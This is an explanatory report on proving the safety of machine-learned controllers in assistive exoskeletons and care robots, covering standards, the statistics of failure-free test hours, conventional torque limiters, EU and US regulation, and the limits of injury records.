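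The most direct guidance on learned models is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It therefore addresses wrong predictions as well as failed parts. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance instead of requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a follow-up specification with requirements, TS 22440-1. BSI's published scope for this series includes specific details on machine learning.

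### Three million hours without a failure

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* explains that an independent assessor typically reviews the design documents or source code and then tests the machine. Some tests use a stand-in for a person. For driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4 describes two dark cylinders that represent someone standing and someone lying down. Any laboratory can repeat such a test, but a cylinder can't represent a person who is about to sit down or change their mind. Evidence about a learned gate that decides when to help therefore has to come mainly from people using the robot.

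The amount of evidence needed depends on the target. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*

To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a maker would need about three million hours without one. The next table applies the same calculation to the ranges in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a page from a product manual. The last two columns show what a maker would need to demonstrate the upper end of each range.

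| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 users, 2 hours a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 | 5 months |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million | 16 months |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million | 4 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million | 41 years |

A failure during the trial increases the number of hours required. To show a failure rate below one in a million per hour, the maker needs 4.7 million hours with one failure, 6.3 million with two and 7.8 million with three. The maker also has to fix the trial's length in advance. Suppose it plans three million hours, sees one failure, and then extends the trial to 4.7 million. A device with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

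The calculation also assumes that each hour is an independent test. Ten people would have to use the robot day and night for 34 years to supply three million hours, and the result could still be misleading. Suppose 5% of users have a gait that causes a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours, and everyone else is safe. The average rate across all users is 50 failures per million hours, far above the limit for level d. But there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen testers include nobody with that gait, and the trial would then find no failures however long it lasted. The number of people therefore matters more than the number of recordings, as it does in conformal calibration.

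The hours also have to resemble real use. A million hours of walking on level ground provide no evidence about stairs, and time spent sitting with the device on adds to the total without testing the decisions that matter.

A software update largely restarts the count, because retraining a network can change any of its decisions. If a company updated its gate every three months, about 16,500 people would have to use each version for two hours a day to complete the proof by the time the next version replaced it.

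Engineers can keep some of the old evidence by running the new network on recorded sensor readings. If it makes the same decisions throughout a recorded session, that session would have gone the same way and still counts. Once a decision differs, the rest of the recording is unreliable, because the robot's actions affect what its sensors read next. Most updates are meant to change some decisions, so engineers often have to repeat the sessions that matter most.

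### A simple limiter around the learned gate

Makers can avoid most of this testing by basing the safety claim on a limiter, a conventional circuit or short program that caps the force, speed or torque a motor can deliver. Engineers can verify its logic by established methods and calculate its performance level from its components. The learned gate then only has to make the robot useful. This is the second arrangement in the ISO/IEC report, a conventional safety function for AI-controlled equipment.

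A more complex safety controller can also respond to the person's behaviour, but the proof then needs more assumptions. Gleirscher and Calinescu's *Verification of deciding requirements* gives guidance on such controllers for factory robots that work alongside people. If someone enters the robot's area at the wrong time, the controller detects it, switches the robot to a safer mode, alerts the person and resumes work once the danger has passed. A model checker can verify that the controller responds correctly to every detected event. The proof assumes that the sensors are dependable, that people behave within reasonable limits, and that the robot obeys a stop signal promptly. A torque cap doesn't need the assumption about people's behaviour, because it works the same way whatever the person does.

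The force cap still has to be low enough not to hurt the person but high enough for the robot to help. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, a review of robots for gait training, describes safe limits for continuous contact between people and robots as "much needed". The force limits in the dressing trials ranged from 18 to 120 newtons.

ISO's 2024 draft defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that the user can overpower, so the limit depends on the user's strength. This suits a healthy worker, but a paralysed person could not overpower an exoskeleton strong enough to lift them out of a chair.

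Even a well-chosen cap on force or torque does not prevent every harm. If an ankle needs 20 newton-metres to push off, the cap must be at least that high, but the same torque could trip the wearer if it arrives as the foot lands on a stair. The limiter allows both pushes because they differ only in timing. It also allows zero torque, so it does not prevent a fall when the robot withdraws support that the person was relying on. A gripper can open and drop a hot drink with almost no force. Sustained pressure can damage skin over several hours even when the force is well below the limit.

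Designers can add conditions to catch more of these errors. For example, a switch in the sole could block all torque while the foot is in the air. This would stop the boots from pushing during a jump, but not from mistiming a push on the stairs when the foot is on the ground. To catch that error, the limiter would have to recognise stairs, and would then have the same problem as the learned gate.

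For a wearable robot, the gate therefore keeps some responsibility for safety, but the limiter can make the evidence much easier to collect. The rate of falls caused by mistimed pushes is the rate of those pushes multiplied by the chance that one causes a fall. Suppose a maker wants to show that the result is below one in a million hours. It could divide the proof into two trials:

1. In 3,000 hours of normal use, the gate never orders a mistimed push. This supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 hours.
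2. In a laboratory, researchers deliberately deliver 3,000 mistimed pushes at the capped torque to people in harnesses, and nobody would have fallen. This supports a chance below 1 in 1,000 per push.

Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, and the testing takes thousands of hours and pushes instead of millions of hours. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. The calculation is valid only if enough different people take part and the laboratory pushes are at least as disruptive as real ones. It also requires a far better gate than that of the ankle boots, whose controller was wrongly active much more often than once in 1,000 hours.

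The torque cap can also lower the performance level that a safety function must meet. In the 2024 draft, that level depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. If the cap turns a likely fall into a brief stumble, a lower level may be enough.

### The law in Europe and the United States

ISO 13482 is voluntary, but BSI explains that a court could use it as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident. The binding rules come from legislation and differ for medical and non-medical devices.

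In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, makers must involve an independent assessment body when certifying safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, or machines with such safety systems built in. If a machine's control system has self-evolving behaviour, the machine must stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions, with each record kept for a year.

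The compulsory assessment applies only if the learned part performs a safety function, which gives makers another reason to assign safety to a conventional limiter. But if a mistimed push within the torque cap can trip someone, a maker will find it hard to argue that the gate has no safety role. It is also open to dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a network that was trained during development but no longer changes after sale.

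The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. These were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, which is the more likely category for an assistive robot.

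In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates powered exoskeletons that patients wear on paralysed or weakened legs. They are class II (moderate-risk) devices and require a prescription. Makers usually have to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA lists nine such decisions, three of them for devices from Wandercraft.

Makers also have to meet special controls. Innolitics' *K171909 · Cyberdyne, Inc* (2017), a copy of one clearance, lists electrical, thermal, mechanical and battery safety tests, among others. The regulation also requires software verification, validation and a hazard analysis, but it sets no maximum failure rate per hour. According to the copy of the regulation in Innolitics' *Powered Exoskeleton*, the labelling must describe the adverse events in clinical tests and the conditions of those tests, including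 supervision, obstacles and terrain. These conditions show roughly where the clinical evidence for a learned gate applies, which would exclude stairs if the device was tested only indoors on flat floors.

*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists the nine risks that FDA identified when it classified these devices. Besides unintended movement and stoppage, they include falls, skin damage, premature battery failure and use error. None refers specifically to a wrong prediction by software that is working as designed. A fall caused by such a prediction would still count as a fall, but the category would not show what caused it.

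A significant change to a device's software can require a new FDA submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to get approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan has three parts under FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. A change that follows the approved plan needs no new submission. A company could use a plan to retrain its gate on data from new users, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests. The plan simplifies the approval of an update but does not reduce the hours needed to prove a low failure rate.

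### What the injury records can and cannot show

Reports of past injuries could reveal failures that trials missed. The FDA collects reports of deaths and injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and of malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report, while clinicians and patients may choose to. For powered exoskeletons, the FDA counts two reports in 2021, two in 2022, one in 2023, six in 2024 and six in 2025.

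These 17 reports do not give a failure rate because the count does not include hours of use. The rate would be one report per million hours if people had used the devices for 17 million hours, but 100 per million if they had used them for 170,000. The increase in 2024 could reflect more dangerous devices, more users or more complete reporting.

Published trials have a clearer record of use, but many omit information about harm. The *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. Eighteen studies reported mild to moderate events, such as skin abrasions, back pain and dizziness. The review's list of these events also includes two fractures and a severe overextension of the knee. Only one study reported falls, in three patients. In an earlier review, *Gait speed using powered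 robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, five of 15 articles did not state whether any adverse events occurred.

The two reviews appear to describe the same three people who fell, but give different causes. The earlier review attributes falls by two participants to programming errors in the exoskeleton and more than ten falls by the third to faulty crutches. The later review attributes only one participant's fall to programming errors and reports that the other two fell while starting to walk with crutches. If reviewers cannot agree on whether software caused a particular fall, such records are a poor basis for estimating how often software causes falls.

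More recent trials report harm in greater detail. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a trial of the ABLE leg exoskeleton, reported 81 adverse events in 242 sessions. Assessors attributed eight to the device, and none were serious. A later trial of the same device, *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, reported 17 events in 100 exoskeleton sessions and 31 in 100 sessions with conventional leg braces. Most of these events involved skin damage or pain, which a cap on peak torque might not prevent.

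A comparison group also helps separate the risks of the device from those of the user's condition. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, 15.4% of the exoskeleton group had a serious adverse event, compared with 16.9% of the group without one. Two fractures were related to the exoskeleton. Both happened without a fall, when people first stood and stepped in the device, and may have been existing, undiagnosed fractures. The researchers added foot X-rays to the screening rather than changing the controller, and no more device-related fractures occurred.

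*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, also found that adverse events were mostly mild, but that researchers varied considerably in how they monitored and reported them. Upper-limb devices rarely led to serious events, while walking devices caused a wider range of problems, including knee pain and blisters.

The absence of falls in a trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the sessions were independent, having no falls in 242 sessions would be consistent with a fall rate as high as about 1.2% per session, or one fall in 81 sessions. Trial staff also prevent falls that could happen at home. Every study in the 2015 review of gait speed used an overhead tether, close guarding or similar precautions.

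To connect an injury to a wrong prediction, investigators would need to know what the gate decided just before the injury, which a log of sensor readings and decisions would show, and what the person was doing, which video or an interview soon afterward could show. The EU's new rule on recording safety-related decisions could make such logs more common, but only for machines whose makers accept that the software performs a safety function.
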